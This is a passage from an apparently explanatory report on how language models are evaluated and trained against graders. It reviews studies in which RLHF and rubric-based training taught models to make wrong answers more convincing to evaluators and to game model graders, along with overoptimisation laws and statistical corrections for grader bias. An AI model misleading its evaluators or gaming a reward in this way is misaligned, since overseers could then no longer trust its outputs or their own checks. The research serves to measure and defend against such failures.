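| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so evaluators were accepting more wrong answers to the same questions. With the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance after training.

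Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

The evaluators' comments suggest that before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. The comments also suggest that the trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One evaluator was certain that a program worked after it passed the evaluator's own four tests, but it passed only about 27% of the benchmark's tests.

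As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness. Their correctness improved, and the acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. Since the training method was the same, this suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

The study still has large limitations. The models were small even for 2024, and three minutes is far too short to read most of the passages. Before any RLHF, evaluators were wrong on the reading task more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so we can learn little from the study about people who can check an answer. Wen and colleagues deliberately used a weak programming reward, which they defend by noting that its correlation with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63). But this also makes the result less surprising, because they trained a model to pass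 simple tests and people then checked its work with simple tests.

### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR 2026 blog track) found a more serious problem in the code, which cut each passage off after about 480 tokens during training. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set did not contain enough information to answer the questions. The language model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one because it didn't see the passage at all.

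With the original setup and the general reward, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the slight fall in accuracy as the training reward rose. Each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

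Wen and colleagues replied in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that the flawed rewards were part of the design, since a person with little time can't check a long article either, and that many RLHF developers shorten their inputs. A commenter objected that they had not understood the work as a study of deliberately flawed training, and neither had the researchers who cited it. The objection is fair, because the original paper presents its methods as standard practice and does not mention the shortened passages.

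The reading results therefore support only the narrower claim that training a model on a reward that can't detect errors can produce wrong answers that people accept more often. They don't show that ordinary RLHF makes a model more persuasive instead of more accurate. The narrower claim still matters because graders of all kinds often have to judge answers they can't check.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether their trained model's remaining mistakes, on 28% of questions, had become harder for people to spot. A model could easily become both more accurate and more convincing when it is wrong. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment. In that experiment, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The programming result is less in doubt than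 the reading result, but it also needs to be replicated.

### Why the true score peaks and then falls

Tracing how approval and quality diverge during training requires a great many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers that a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters had compared. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

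They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far either method had moved the model, they used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after optimisation. With d as the square root of that divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

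best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains run out. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It drops to 0.75 at d = 3, which corresponds to picking the best of about 22,000, and returns to zero at d = 4. Under reinforcement learning, both the rise and the fall require a larger divergence.

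Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve to those results afterwards.

Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two scores, but not the fall. If a proxy's score is true quality plus unrelated noise that varies as much, an answer that scores 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point better than average. Choosing higher-scoring answers would therefore still improve quality, but by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers becoming unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

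Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline or made it gentler. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The penalty InstructGPT used to keep a model close to its starting point had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. According to the paper's formula, collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy should help more, because the proxy then learns from the kind of answers the model now writes.

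The same rise and fall can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

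Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(min(log M, K))

Once K passes about log M, the data can't support any further improvement, and more optimisation risks making the model worse. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit on improvement by only about 12%. The formula fitted well in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons and much smaller models learned from them.

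All these experiments treat a model's verdicts as the truth, so they leave out the further gap between what human labellers choose and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Wen and colleagues studied that gap, so their study would be worth repeating properly.

### Training against a rubric

Some developers now use scores from a model grader with a rubric as the training reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The bias can grow during training because the model writes more of whatever the grader overrates. In extreme cases, graders can be made to reward answers with no real content.

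In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this growth. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. The training grader was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same criteria, but its grades were not used in training.

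On answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. The researchers then measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the training grader had just begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. So although GPT-4o-mini seemed fairly accurate on ordinary answers, by the end of training most of the new improvements in its grades were wrong by the panel's standard.

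A separate medical benchmark showed the same difference. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

A better grader didn't solve every problem, because the rubric was incomplete. With the rubric, the panel chose the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B over the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models chose the original on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

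About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was for making true claims or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so a model can score well by adding material. If a rubric for the Berlin Wall question gave marks for the date, the press conference and the border crossings, the warm answer would earn all three and lose nothing for the error "38 years".

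No person checked which of the two medical models was better. The panel may simply have been biased against long answers, since the trained model lost most on conciseness. But the number of incorrect claims also rose during training, which is harder to attribute to a stylistic preference. The researchers found that, on individual criteria, panel members agreed with human experts about as much as experts usually agree with each other.

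A developer could watch for the point where the training grader's score and an outside grader's score diverge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias in either grader can't cause this divergence, because it shifts the whole curve by the same amount. But many biases depend on the answer. If the outside grader penalizes length and answers grow longer during training, its score will fall even if their quality doesn't. A divergence is therefore a good reason to read the answers, but it doesn't prove that they have become worse.

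Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank while training was teaching the model to meet the criteria, and it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. GPT-4o-mini's scores didn't reveal that peak, because they kept rising until the end of training, or nearly so.

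Other researchers try to prevent the problem. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

### When the evaluator shares the reward's mistakes

Suppose a reward model and a separate evaluator each accept 20% of ordinary wrong answers. Training fills the language model's output with wrong answers that the reward model accepts. If the evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, it will still accept only 20% of these answers. If it makes the same mistakes, it will accept all of these answers, and its scores will rise throughout training. Both kinds of evaluator would look equally accurate in a validation study on ordinary text. An evaluator that learned from the same preferences as the reward model, or that belongs to the same model family, may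 share the reward model's mistakes, so its approval is weak evidence of improvement.

New human raters don't necessarily avoid this problem. InstructGPT's reward models predicted new contractors' choices almost as well as those of the contractors whose data they were trained on, so the new contractors probably overlooked many of the same things.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *Preference Leakage*. Developers often train a "student" model on text written by a stronger model, then use that stronger model or a related one to grade the student. Preference leakage is the extra credit the student gets because of this relationship. It differs from self-preference because the grader didn't write the answers it is judging.

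Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models, the students, on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers compare the students. For a pair of teachers, the leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is with its own teacher as grader than its average across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other's student 40%, each student would average 50% and the score would be 20%.

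| Teachers compared | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large only in pairs that include Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have had no bias towards their own students, or their preferences may have been so similar that each favoured the other's students as well as its own. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only how far two graders differ, so a low score doesn't show that either grader is unbiased.

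Leakage depended on how close the grader was to the teacher. In the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison, it averaged 8.9% when the graders were other models from the teachers' own series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and 2.8% when they were from older series. It also depended on the training method. When the teachers only chose between the students' answers, which is closer to RLHF, leakage fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Leakage apparently comes mostly from students copying a teacher's writing, and less from learning its preferences.

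The teachers couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote an answer was right 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini. Asking a grader about its training or telling it to be fair is therefore unlikely to be enough. In a test on human-labelled answers, a prompt meant to reduce the bias raised it slightly, from 17.8 to 18.3, while adjusting the grader's scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

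### Fixed graders and newer models

A grader can also become less accurate simply because the models it grades have changed. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained graders on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The older models answered 17% to 26% of its competition maths questions correctly, and the newer ones 42% to 50%. As in JudgeBench, each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

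Three models were each trained as graders in three ways, and all nine graders were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Part of the drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which would be hard for any grader to catch. But graders trained on the newer answers did better on them in every case, by up to 7.6 points, so unfamiliarity was also part of the problem. Graders trained on newer answers still did fairly well on older ones, losing at most 3.3 points and sometimes gaining.

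These losses are modest, but nobody had trained the newer models against these graders. Mahmoud and colleagues' results with GPT-4o-mini suggest that the loss can be much larger when a model has been trained against its grader. A developer who keeps the same grader for several generations of a model and uses that grader's scores to decide what to train next is exposed to both problems.

### What independence would require

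An evaluator should have no part in training, including the choice between versions of a model. If a developer saves 50 versions and releases the one that the evaluator scores highest, that is best-of-n sampling with n = 50, and that version's score will be somewhat too high. A second evaluator that had no part in training or selection can give a less biased estimate.

The evaluator should also come from a different model family and have been trained on different preferences. This is hard to verify, because companies seldom disclose their training data, and text from one company's models often ends up in another's. Several graders from different companies are better than one, but they can still make the same errors.

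Giving graders better evidence may help more than replacing them. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the evaluators had three minutes, while the people who set the correct answers had no time limit. Another group of hurried evaluators would probably have accepted many of the same wrong answers. Evaluators with more time, the source text or a way to run thorough tests can catch mistakes that the training reward couldn't detect.

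A developer also needs to measure the evaluator's errors again after training, on the trained model's own answers. This requires careful people to check a sample that includes answers the evaluator passed, because the mistakes that training has encouraged will be among them. In the example of 100 questions, people checking the 78 answers that passed after training would find that 24 were wrong, whereas those checking the 22 that failed would find nothing unusual.

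## What model grading costs, and how many human labels it saves

Developers who have people check a sample of answers from every new model must pay for that work each time. Model verdicts are much cheaper, so developers often have a model grade thousands of answers, have people label a few hundred, and use those labels to correct the grader's mistakes. The savings depend on both the price of a model verdict and how well it predicts a careful person's judgment.

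### The price of 10,000 verdicts

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 comparisons, each with 2,000 tokens of instructions, prompt and answers. Grading every pair in both orders takes 40 million input tokens. OpenAI's product page for GPT-5.4 lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens, so the input costs $100. Output costs $15 per million tokens, so a 200-token explanation for each of the 20,000 verdicts adds $60.

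People would need 500 hours to make the same 10,000 comparisons at three minutes each. In *Get expert human feedback, fast*, Prolific, a British platform that recruits people for studies and AI work, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour. It usually charges companies a further 42.8%, which brings the total for the 500 hours to about $8,600.

Specialists cost more. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, though this covers other AI training work as well as grading. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters offer up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for some physicists and $400 for attorneys.

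| Who grades the 10,000 pairs | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 in, $0.50 out per million tokens | $6 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 in, $15 out | $160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 in, $50 out | $600 |
| Crowdworkers on Prolific | $12 an hour plus fee | $8,600 |
| Workers at the median advertised rate | $50 an hour | $25,000 |
| Attorneys at the top advertised rate | $400 an hour | $200,000 |

The GPT-6 prices are OpenAI's standard rates from autumn 2026; OpenAI also offers half-price tiers. A grader that reasons at length costs more, because reasoning tokens are billed as output. With 2,000 tokens of output per verdict, the GPT-5.4 bill would be $700.

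Three minutes per comparison is optimistic for human graders. Feng and colleagues' graduate-level researchers averaged 7.3 to 10.4 minutes, which would raise the Prolific bill to between $21,000 and $30,000. The advertised rates exclude any fee the recruiting company adds, and they vary widely. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median rate for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at one company to $300 at another.

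Prolific cites research suggesting that low pay attracts a narrower group of participants, and that avoiding this requires hourly pay of about $12.50 for short studies and $16 for half-hour ones. A developer who lowers pay to save money may therefore change whose preferences the evaluation measures.

Both methods also have setup costs, such as recruiting raters or writing a rubric, and a model grader's verdicts need checking against human labels. Suppose setup takes 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour for either method, and validating the model takes 200 comparisons judged by three crowdworkers each, which adds about $510. The first evaluation then costs about $4,700 with GPT-5.4 and $12,600 with people. These added costs make the model less than three times cheaper than people overall, compared with more than fifty times cheaper for the verdicts alone.

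Model grading's cost advantage grows when the developer tests the next version. If the setup still works, human grading costs another $8,600, while grading with GPT-5.4 costs $160, or about $670 with fresh validation labels. Frequent testing therefore strongly favours model grading, provided its verdicts are useful.

### What a raw pass rate measures

Many evaluations simply report the share of answers that the grader passed. Let θ be the share of answers that are actually good. The grader passes good answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and passes bad answers at a rate of one minus its specificity. Its pass rate p is therefore:

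p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 passes 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones. These are roughly the rates of the lenient graders in Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on student programs. If model A is right 80% of the time, its correct answers add 0.8 × 0.96 = 76.8% to its score and its wrong answers add 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%, for a total of 91.8%. Model B, which is right 70% of the time, scores 89.7%.

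Both scores are too high, and a 10-point gap has shrunk to 2.1 points. A model that was always wrong would score 75% and a perfect one 96%, so all scores fall within a 21-point range. The width of that range, 0.21, is the grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that any imperfect grader overrates models below a certain true score and underrates those above it. That score is about 95% with these error rates, and 75% for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

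A smaller gap is harder to detect, but it can still be detected with more verdicts. Telling A from B with reasonable confidence would take about 150 correctly labelled answers from each model, or about 1,500 of the grader's verdicts on each. Verdicts are cheap enough to make 1,500 affordable. But this works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for both models.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even an accurate grader can rank models in the wrong order. For example, a model's own answers might serve as the key for 100 true-or-false questions and be right on 84. Model C gets those 84 right and 6 more, for a true score of 90. Model D gets the same 84 right and 10 more, for a true score of 94. On the 16 questions where the key is wrong, each model loses a mark for a right answer and gains one for a wrong answer, so C scores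 94 against the key and D scores 90.

In a similar test on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the researchers used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, to score Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it with some of its errors corrected. The resulting ranking was badly distorted. They also proved that a grader with an agreement rate of r can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction, and by different amounts for different models. To guarantee the right order for two models whose scores differ by two points, the grader would need over 99% agreement on each. Real graders often do better than this worst case.

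### Working backwards from the error rates

If a developer knows the grader's error rates, the formula for the pass rate can be solved for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For model A, it gives (0.918 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.80, which is the true score.

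The correction divides by a small number, which magnifies any error in the numerator. Suppose the specificity is really 0.25. If the developer believes it is 0.30, the correction gives 0.218 / 0.26, or 83.8%. If the developer believes it is 0.20, the correction gives 73.8%. A five-point error in the specificity therefore moves the result by four to six points.

To estimate the grader's error rates, people label a calibration set that the grader has also graded. Only bad answers can be used to measure the grader's specificity, and only one in five of model A's answers is bad. Estimating specificity to within five points takes about 290 bad answers, so people would have to label about 1,440 answers to find enough. The share of good answers among those 1,440 would already give model A's score to within about two points, without using the grader.

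The comparison is just as unfavourable to the grader with a smaller set of 200 human labels. Those labels alone would give model A's score to within about 5.5 points. Using them to calibrate the grader, then applying the correction to an unlimited number of its verdicts, would give the score to within about 17 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone. A grader that recognises good and bad answers equally well has to be right at least 85% of the time. Even a grader that is right 90% of the time helps only if the evaluated model's true score lies between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to grade, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

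They also illustrate how many calibration labels a developer might need. In one case, where the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. That number shouldn't be treated as a rule of thumb, because the raw pass rate in that case is 30%, which corrects to a true score of zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. If the true score were 50%, an interval that narrow would take about 640 labels with the same grader, or about 380 with human grading alone.

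When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini estimate six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, the raw rates were biased for all six, and the correction removed most of the bias. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, so they would rarely show which of two good models was better.

### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

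The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn about the grader, although they also contain direct evidence about the evaluated model. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. In its basic form, it has two steps:

estimate = average model verdict on many answers − bias measured on the calibration set

Suppose that, of 200 calibration answers, people pass 160 and the grader passes 184. The grader's pass rate is 12 points too high. If it passes 91.8% of another 100,000 answers, the estimated human pass rate for those answers is 91.8 − 12 = 79.8%.

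This estimate is right on average, whatever mistakes the grader makes, as long as the calibration answers are a random sample of those being evaluated. It can still be imprecise, because the measured bias depends on which 200 answers were sampled. With this grader, the measured bias varies slightly more from sample to sample than the human pass rate does, so the developer would have done better to ignore the grader and report the human pass rate.

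A refined version avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the grader:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (grader's pass rate on the other answers − its pass rate on the calibration set)

The term in brackets shows whether the calibration set was unusually easy or hard. If the grader passes a larger share of answers in the calibration set than elsewhere, that set probably contained too many good answers, so the term lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how well the grader's verdicts track the human labels. If the verdicts are uncorrelated with the human labels, λ is zero and the estimate is just the human pass rate.

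In the running example, the best weight is about 0.45. Suppose that, by chance, people pass 170 of the 200 calibration answers, or 85%, when the true score is 80%. The grader would typically pass about 186 of those answers, or 93%, compared with 91.8% on the other answers. The estimate falls by 0.45 × 1.2, or about half a point, to 84.5%. The adjustment is in the right direction but small, because the grader passes so many bad answers that its pass rate barely changes when the sample is unusual.

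### Why more verdicts stop helping

Dorner and colleagues calculate how much a developer could gain from this method with unlimited free verdicts. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the reference labels, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. The verdicts can account for a share ρ² of the variation in the human labels. Enough of them will remove that share of the uncertainty, but only more human labels can reduce the rest. The human labels therefore become worth at most this many times their actual number:

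1 / (1 − ρ²)

The researchers prove that no other unbiased method can beat this one if it has only a random calibration set and yes-or-no verdicts.

In the running example, the grader agrees with the reference on 82% of model A's answers, but ρ is only about 0.31, so ρ² is 0.094 and the cap is 1.10. Even with unlimited grader verdicts, 200 human labels are only as informative as about 221 human labels without the grader.

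The two figures differ so much because simply passing every one of model A's answers would already give 80% agreement.

At crowdworkers' rates, those 21 extra labels would have cost about $18. That is less than the roughly $80 it costs to have GPT-5.4 grade 10,000 single answers of 2,000 tokens, once each and with short explanations. If each label took an expert an hour at $50, the extra labels would cost about $1,050, and the model grading would be cheaper. In both cases, the extra labels would cost about a tenth of the human labelling bill.

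Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a grader can at most halve the number of human labels needed to evaluate a new model that may be better than the grader. This holds when the grader's agreement with the reference is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, because ρ² then can't exceed one half. A developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500, however many verdicts the grader provides.

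For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the grader agrees with the reference on 90. The grader then makes 10 mistakes, as many as there are bad answers. It is most informative if it catches all 10 bad answers and wrongly fails 10 good ones, though only half the answers it fails are then bad. In this best case, ρ² is 0.44 and the cap is 1.8. The cap would be lower if some of the 10 mistakes were missed bad answers. As bad answers become rarer, the best-case cap approaches 2, provided the grader still makes as many mistakes as there are bad answers.

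In practice the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, the best possible gain was often well below a factor of two, even when a stronger model graded a somewhat weaker one. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts were compared with experts', the gain approached but never reached two for some models. In earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, it rarely exceeded 50%.

The same limit applies when crowdworkers supply the cheap verdicts and experts supply the reference labels. The crowdworkers' majority vote then replaces the model grader in all these formulas. If that vote is less accurate than the model under test, even unlimited crowd labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

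### When the savings are larger

The factor of two assumes that grading an answer is about as hard as producing it, which is often false when the grader has the official answer or can run a program. Dorner and colleagues show that the cap rises to four if the grader makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, and to twenty if it makes a tenth as many.

Developers also test many models that are weaker than the best available grader, such as small, cheap models. In the MMLU experiments, a yes-or-no grader exceeded the limit only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A specialised grader can also do better than the limit suggests if it has plenty of labelled examples to train on.

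Suppose a grader correctly judges 95% of good answers and 95% of bad ones, and the evaluated model is right 60% of the time. Then ρ² is about 0.80 and the cap is about 5, so 200 human labels could replace 1,000. The best graders of 2026 reach 95% on JudgeBench's difficult pairs, so large savings are realistic on some tasks. The savings shrink as the evaluated model improves: with the same grader and a model that is right 90% of the time, the cap falls to about 2.5.

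Replacing the grader's yes-or-no verdicts with the probability it gives each answer can also increase the savings in human labels a little. When Dorner and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the savings rose for every model they tested. They were slightly above a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the grader, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the grader.

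### Reusing a calibration set for another model

Measuring the grader's error rates once and reusing them for every model saves labelling a new calibration set for each one. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction allows this even if one model gives far more good answers than another. Reusing the rates is safe only if the grader's chance of misjudging a good answer is the same for every model, and likewise for a bad answer. Prediction-powered inference subtracts a bias that depends on the mix of good and bad answers, so that bias has to be measured again for each model.

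Suppose model B's wrong answers are more convincing than model A's, and the grader catches 15% of them, compared with 25% of model A's. Training against a similar grader could easily cause this. If model B is right 70% of the time, its pass rate is 92.7%. Correcting this with the error rates measured on model A gives 84.3%, which is higher than model A's 80%, so a developer relying on the corrected scores would release the worse model.

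Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true scores. Fiedler measured each grader's error rates on Qwen's answers alone and used them to correct both models' scores, as a developer might with no budget to label a new model's answers.

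Gemma answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly, and Qwen answered 71.8%. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, calibrated on each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

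The raw pass rates already favoured the wrong model, because Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. When the same error rates are used for both models, the correction divides the raw gap by Youden's J, which was 0.38 for Qwen. This made a gap that was already in the wrong direction 2.6 times as large, and the confidence interval, from −49 to −19 points, did not reveal the error.

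Calibrating on each model separately took twice as many labels, and with the Rogan-Gladen correction it produced intervals more than 90 points wide. Prediction-powered inference also calibrated on each model separately, but it used no more labels than the shared calibration because it split them between the two models. It correctly put Gemma ahead but made the lead about three times too large. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's good reasoning from its bad (J was 0.09), so the estimate of Gemma's score depended almost entirely on the human labels. The calibration questions, about a third of the 717 in biology, may by chance have been easier for Gemma.

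Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, along with the difference in J between the models and a confidence interval for that difference. This would have given clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the differences in J were small enough to be chance. The true gap between the two models in maths was only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference gave gaps of less than one point.

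A developer who wants to share a calibration set across models needs human labels on each model's outputs to check whether sharing is safe, and collecting them uses up much of the saving. Sharing makes most sense for a long series of similar models, once a few checks have shown that the grader makes similar errors on them. Even then, I would distrust a shared set for comparing models whose scores are close.

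### Putting bounds on the grader's errors

Savings are capped because the developer has to measure the grader's bias with the same scarce human labels. If the developer already knew the grader's exact error rates, the cap would disappear. In the running example, 200 human labels combined with 10,000 grader verdicts would then be worth about 1,140 human labels, instead of about 220.

Nobody knows a grader's exact error rates, but a developer may be able to set limits on them, such as saying that the grader catches between 20% and 35% of bad answers. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use such limits when estimating the true score. Their method looks for the true score, sensitivity and specificity that together best explain all the human labels and model verdicts, considering only error rates within the limits. This prevents implausible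 estimates of the error rates when there are few labels.

In their experiments, the bounds came from the labelled data itself, as ranges with a 75% chance of containing the true rate. Compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, this lowered the average squared error on tests of toxicity and safety by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. The modest gain makes sense, since bounds drawn from the same labels add no new information about the grader. Estimating the error rates separately for answers the grader was more confident about and those it was less confident about lowered the squared error by up to about 30%.

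If the true error rate lies outside the bounds, the estimate will be biased however much data the developer collects, even though it will look increasingly precise. Bounds are therefore most useful when labels are very scarce, and a developer with plenty of labels is better off not using bounds.

Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, as they should be in a safety test, a grader's false-alarm rate (the share of harmless answers it flags) matters more than its miss rate. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and a grader flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 2.9% of all answers. If the developer believes it flags only 1% of harmless answers, the corrected estimate will be that 2.1% of answers are harmful, about twice the true figure. It is therefore worth using human labels to measure the false-alarm rate.

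### If the human labels are wrong

Every method here assumes that the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues say so explicitly, and also assume that people either agree or have some rule for settling disagreements. The assumption that labels are correct fails when a person would give a different verdict on another day, or when everyone on a panel overlooks the same problem.

Suppose 80% of model A's answers are good, and people pass 98% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. Their pass rate is then 84.4%. As the number of human labels grows, the estimate from prediction-powered inference will approach 84.4%, and the confidence interval will narrow around that figure. The interval measures how far the estimate might be from the pass rate these people would give if they labeled every answer, so it doesn't account for the 4.4 points by which that rate exceeds the true share of good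 answers.

The correction can even cancel out a grader's correct judgments. If people miss the error in the warm Berlin Wall answer and pass it, a grader that fails it will seem too strict. Prediction-powered inference will then raise the estimated score to offset this apparent strictness, which undoes the effect of every similar error the grader caught.

If a second rater with more time and a reference book overturns one label in ten, a developer would probably do better to spend the money for the next 1,000 quick labels on checking the first 200.

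## How the two methods have performed in deployed systems

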